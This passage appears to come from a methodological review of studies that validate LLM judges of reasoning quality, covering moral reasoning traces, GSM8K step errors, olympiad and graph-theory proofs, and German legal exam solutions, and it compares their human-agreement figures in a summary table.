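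The assistants also didn't apply the scale as instructed. Only 23 of the 90 ratings fell in the band the form prescribed for the trace's number of switches, and none did for the traces with the most switches. The assistants used only nine different values, and 35 of the 90 ratings were exactly 80. Huang and colleagues calculate that sampling noise alone should have produced differences of about 1.6 points between the types' average ratings, but the largest difference was 0.1. Averages this close would occur only about once in a thousand such studies, even if raters saw no difference between the types. The ratings may therefore reflect a habit of answering "about 80" more than any view about switching.

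The metric is therefore neither refuted by the human ratings nor supported by the model's. A better study would ask human raters to judge separately how consistently the trace sticks to one theory and how well its parts fit together, and would show the step labels to only half the raters.

It is also doubtful that switching theories is a fault. The third step asks the model to evaluate the situation "from multiple perspectives", so a model that switches there may be following the instruction. In a separate experiment with six models and 100 scenarios, accuracy was 60.8% when models reasoned in steps and could use any theory, but 53.4% when they had to stick to one. However, the model changed its judgement in 88% of persuasion attempts on traces that switched, compared with 68% on traces with one theory. This result comes from only 40 traces, each attacked in three ways, and measures how firmly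 the model held its judgement rather than how coherent its reasoning was.

The labels can depend on tiny differences. The dominant theory typically gets about 35 of the 100 points. In one trace counted as having no switches, deontology and utilitarianism tied in three of the four steps, and breaking those ties the other way would have created a switch.

Huang and colleagues compared the model's points with people's and found an average cosine similarity of 0.859, where 1 means identical proportions. But this measure can easily be high when the points are spread out. A rater who gave every theory 20 points would score 0.89 against a split of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5. The measure also doesn't show how often people and the model chose the same dominant theory, which MRC mostly depends on.

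### Nearly all justified, or hardly any?

In the same study, the assistants and gpt-oss-120b disagreed more sharply about whether switches from one theory to another were logically justified. The assistants said yes in 94.4% of 90 judgements. gpt-oss-120b judged the full set of traces and also gave its confidence. A switch scored that confidence divided by 100 if gpt-oss-120b judged it justified, and 0 if not. Average scores for the three models were between 0.185 and 0.191, which the researchers take as a sign that most switches lack explicit justification.

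The scoring method in the paper's appendix makes the conflict worse. A trace with no switches gets a score of 1 by default, and these traces account for nearly all of the average. The last column below is calculated from the other two and is not in the paper.

| Model | Traces with no switches | Average score, all traces | Implied average, traces with switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.8% | 0.188 | 0.013 |
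| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.7% | 0.191 | 0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.4% | 0.185 | 0.025 |

If the model's confidence was typically around 80, it labeled only 2% or 3% of the switches as justified. Weighting by confidence can't explain the gap, because the assistants' verdicts would average about 0.76 with the same weighting.

The definitions may explain part of the difference between the human and model verdicts. The instructions for people told them to count a switch as justified if the reasoning moves naturally from one consideration to the next, while the model's printed prompt doesn't define "justified". The model may have counted a switch as justified only when the reasoning gave an explicit reason for changing theories, which people rarely give when they turn from duties to consequences. The human assistants may also have been too lenient, or the code may contain another error. A table of human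 and model verdicts on the same switches would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

Huang and colleagues present the 94.4% figure as human validation of the switches. It shows that three people found the switches reasonable, but it doesn't measure their agreement with the model, whose verdicts seem to have been the opposite in almost every case.

### A before-and-after claim with a weak judge

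A judge should be easier to validate on school mathematics, where problems have correct answers. Samineni and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to test whether reinforcement learning improves a model's steps as well as its answers. They trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters, on GSM8K problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. GPT-4o translated each response into logic and tagged any false premise, false rule, calculation error or formatting error. They counted a response with no tags as free of errors.

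One study tested GPT-4o as a judge on 200 responses that people had labelled, 100 with no error and 25 with each of four types of error. Its accuracy was 57.8%. If that is the share of all 200 responses it labelled correctly, a judge that never reported an error would have scored 50%. But 57.8% of 200 isn't a whole number, so the figure may be the average of the accuracies for the five labels, in which case that judge would have scored 20%. The paper doesn't report how many people labelled the responses or how well they agreed.

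The judge may do better than 57.8% at detecting whether a response has an error, and the measure of coherence depends only on that, not on the type of error. However, GPT-4o is instructed not to flag an error when in doubt, and any errors it misses make a model look more coherent than it is.

The list of errors also has no category for contradictions. In one of the prompt's examples, a model writes that each planet has 8 solar systems and then multiplies the number of planets by 9. A reader would probably call this inconsistent, but the prompt labels it a false premise.

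The paper's most striking result is that, on problems the model could solve only after training, about 85% of the trained model's responses were coherent, compared with 0% before training. But a response counts as coherent only if its answer is correct, so the figure before training had to be 0%. For the same reason, the results can't show that training makes wrong solutions more coherent, although the abstract suggests that coherence can improve without correct solutions.

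The problems that the model solved both before and after training provide a fairer comparison, and coherence on them rose to as much as 96%. This comparison is informative when the model makes one attempt per problem. When it makes 16, a problem counts as coherent if any of the correct responses is free of errors, which favours the model with more correct responses. If the judge passed half of all correct responses, a model with 2 correct attempts at a problem would pass 75% of the time and one with 10 would pass 99.9% of the time, even though their individual responses are equally good.

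The evidence therefore shows only that, on easy problems one small model could already solve, GPT-4o found fewer errors in the model's responses after it was trained. To conclude that the responses contained fewer errors, Samineni and colleagues would need to know how often GPT-4o misjudges responses from each version of the model. Training may have changed the style of the responses and made errors easier or harder for GPT-4o to find.

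### Four scores that may measure one thing

Pathak and colleagues ran a larger comparison with human annotators for their Filtered Reasoning Score, which averages a judge's scores over a model's most confident traces. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each trace from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Ten annotators scored 500 traces with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge came within one point of the annotator for 78% of scores, and the rank correlation was 0.73.

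These figures are respectable, and 78% is well above the 52% that random scores would give. But each trace had only one annotator, so no one knows how often two annotators would have agreed or whether the judge does worse than a person would.

The two figures also pool all four scores, and the paper gives no figure for coherence alone. Pooling can raise a correlation. If the judge and the annotators both tend to give higher marks for factuality than for utility, their scores will rise and fall together even if they disagree about which traces are more factual. The range of models can also raise it, because telling very bad traces from very good ones is easier than ranking similar ones. The models include Gemma-7B, whose most confident traces averaged 26 out of 100, and a DeepSeek model that averaged 88.

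Both the judge and the annotators were given the correct answer. Both may have scored traces lower for wrong answers, which would make them agree even if neither assessed how the steps fit together. Reporting the correlation separately for traces with correct answers would show how much this affected their agreement.

The coherence score may not measure coherence specifically. Across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the average scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another. Factuality correlated less strongly with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four scores.

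The judge may form one general impression of quality and use it for all three scores. The rubric's criteria also overlap, since it penalises unjustified leaps under faithfulness and missing connecting logic under coherence. Or the faults may really occur together, because weak models make all of them. Average scores would then be closely correlated even if a contradiction and an abrupt transition rarely appeared in the same trace. Pathak and colleagues could separate these explanations by adding one kind of fault to good traces and checking whether only the matching score falls.

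One of their examples suggests how the scores can move together. A model is asked to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132. It first finds a factor of 4, then finds 12 by another method, writes that it is confused, checks again and correctly answers 23. The judge gave it 2 out of 5 on every score. The repetition is wasteful, but the model withdrew the 4, so it no longer contradicts itself. A reader who allows for self-correction might score the trace much higher for consistency than for efficiency. Comparing the judge with human annotators who follow the same rubric can't show whether the rubric is too harsh on self-correction.

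Comparisons with other models gave mixed support for GPT-4o-mini's scores. GPT-4o was within one point of GPT-4o-mini for 82% of scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was within one point for 75%. The rank correlation between GPT-4o-mini and a process reward model was only 0.15 over the full range of traces, but 0.78 among the most confident ones.

The judge can compare models without being accurate on every trace. The gap of 16.5 points between two equally accurate models on MATH500 is only 0.66 points on the five-point scale, less than the judge's usual disagreement with people. But the gap is several times the uncertainty from sampling, and random errors largely cancel out over 50 traces, though a consistent preference for one model's style would not. The human study supports using the score to compare general quality of reasoning, but not to report which model contradicts itself more.

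### Experts and models grading proofs

Mathematical proofs are a stricter test because each step should follow from earlier ones and experts broadly agree on what counts as a gap. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) produced 48 proofs by introducing errors into correct solutions to the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose a target grade from 0 to 7 for each proof, then added mistakes that should lower its grade to that target under a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests models on competition problems.

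Two experts graded the proofs independently. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 20 language models tested did as well. Grading these proofs is demanding because a single unjustified step can change the grade of a long proof. But it may be easier than grading natural proofs, whose errors may not fit the marking scheme as closely. The errors in this test were designed around the scheme, and the models received it in one version of the test.

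In one study, a model defended each of the eight possible grades in turn, then repeatedly rated how fair these defences were, concentrating on the most promising grades. Weighted kappa was 26.4% higher than with the best earlier method.

In one study, a language model introduced errors into proofs, and two experts graded 50 of them. Weighted kappa was 0.78 both between the two experts and between the experts and the intended grades. But the experts were always within one point of each other, and within one point of the intended grade only 83% of the time. Equal kappas therefore don't guarantee that large disagreements are equally common.

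On other proofs, a model has agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. *GTBench* (2026) covers graph theory, the mathematics of networks. The kappa between two experts was 0.57 on proofs that models wrote without being prompted to reason step by step, and 0.52 on proofs written with that prompt. A model judge's kappas with the two experts were 0.48 and 0.50 on the first set and 0.64 and 0.55 on the second.

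On the proofs with step-by-step prompting, the judge agreed with each of the two experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Replacing either expert with the judge would therefore not have lowered agreement on this set. This does not show that the judge graded better than the experts, since all three could share some mistakes.

The judge and the experts sometimes agreed on a verdict but gave different reasons for it. On one topic, the experts attributed most errors to hallucination, while the judge attributed most to a wrong algorithm. On another, the judge most often found incomplete reasoning, while the experts most often found a different fault. *GTBench* suggests that the judge struggles with subtle mistakes about definitions in long proofs. Similarly, Santano's scanner flagged most faulty traces but labelled none of the contradictory ones correctly. Such a judge can help select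 proofs for an expert to read, but a table of fault types based on its labels would be misleading.

Automated judges may be more accurate when each is asked a narrower question. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single judge assessing the whole proof agreed poorly with human labels on 80 examples. The researchers replaced it with five specialised judges, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of faults in the steps. Together they reached an F1 score of 0.93. The 80 examples were used during development, so the score on new proofs could be lower, and the researchers still found cases where the judges missed points that an expert would notice.

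The best judge on one collection of proofs may not be the best on another. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best inexpensive open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matched the leading commercial judges on whether a proof passes, at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote improved precision, while a majority vote improved recall. But the best judge changed between samples and benchmarks, so the study doesn't recommend a single one.

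Expert labels are also less independent of an automated judge if the graders use the same technology. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders had graded several hundred proofs before they began to receive a summary of each proof from the model o4-mini, which they found helped them work faster and detect errors. The researchers then checked whether the graders agreed more with o4-mini's verdicts after this change and found no significant difference. That makes a large bias unlikely, but a grader could still overlook an error because the summary left it out. Other studies that give graders such help should run the same check.

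All these proofs are finished arguments written for readers. A raw trace also contains abandoned attempts, which a judge that is good at grading proofs may still mistake for errors.

### Legal arguments, where experts disagree more

Legal reasoning is closer to the reasoning in the clinic trace, because a good legal argument has to apply general rules to particular facts and give competing considerations suitable weight. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested judges on German law exam cases. In this tradition, a solution names the relevant rule, defines its terms, shows how the facts meet each term, and only then reaches a conclusion. Fluent writing can hide a failure to show how the facts meet the terms, and leaving out this step is also a common way for a trace to be incoherent.

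The validation set has 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case has one solution by a person, one by a person with AI help, and one by a model. Three graders assessed each solution without knowing who had written it, and the author of the case assessed it separately. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also not told the source. It received a reference solution and scored ten aspects of each answer, including whether the answer identified the issues and applied the rules to the facts. Its grades correlated with the human grades at 0.76, with a kappa of 0.60.

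Nagl and colleagues also tried six judges on the test from the previous section, which measures whether a judge represents a group of raters as well as one of its members does. Two passed the test on solutions written by people. At most 30 of the 45 solutions were human-written, while the test's designers usually recommend 50 to 100. The result is also of limited use for judging text written by models, because it comes from human-written solutions.

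A judge can pass such a test partly because the graders disagree so much. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 people graded the same 15 German law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades were within a point of the exam's average. Matching a typical grader is therefore a low standard for assessing a single answer. An average over several graders is a more reliable target. Nagl and colleagues also treat the spread of the grades as part of the result instead of assuming each solution has one correct grade.

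### What the results can support

The figures below can't be ranked because the tasks and measures differ. The fourth column shows only whether the raters and the checker could have reached their verdicts separately.

| Study | What was rated | Human raters | Independence | Main result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Coherence of moral reasoning | 3 graduate assistants | Model rater had the metric's rule; people had it but rarely applied it | 0.961 with the model; flat human ratings | The model applies its labels consistently |
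| Samineni and colleagues | Errors in school mathematics | Number not reported | Unclear | 57.8% accuracy | GPT-4o found fewer errors in one small model after training |
| Pathak and colleagues | Four aspects of reasoning | 10, one per trace | Scores hidden; same rubric and correct answers | Rank correlation 0.73; 78% within one point | Comparing models on general quality |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Olympiad proofs with added errors | 2 experts | Experts graded separately | Experts' weighted kappa 0.76; no model matched it | Keeping experts for exact grades |
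| *GTBench* | Graph theory proofs | 2 experts | Separate verdicts | Kappa 0.48–0.64 with experts, who reached 0.52–0.57 | Pass or fail verdicts, but not types of fault |
| *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* | Answers and steps in inequality proofs | Not compared here | Tested on development examples | F1 of 0.93 for five judges | Trying separate judges for separate faults |
| Nagl and colleagues | German legal solutions | 3 blind graders per solution | Source hidden from graders and judge | Correlation 0.76; kappa 0.60 | Comparing average grades, with care over single answers |
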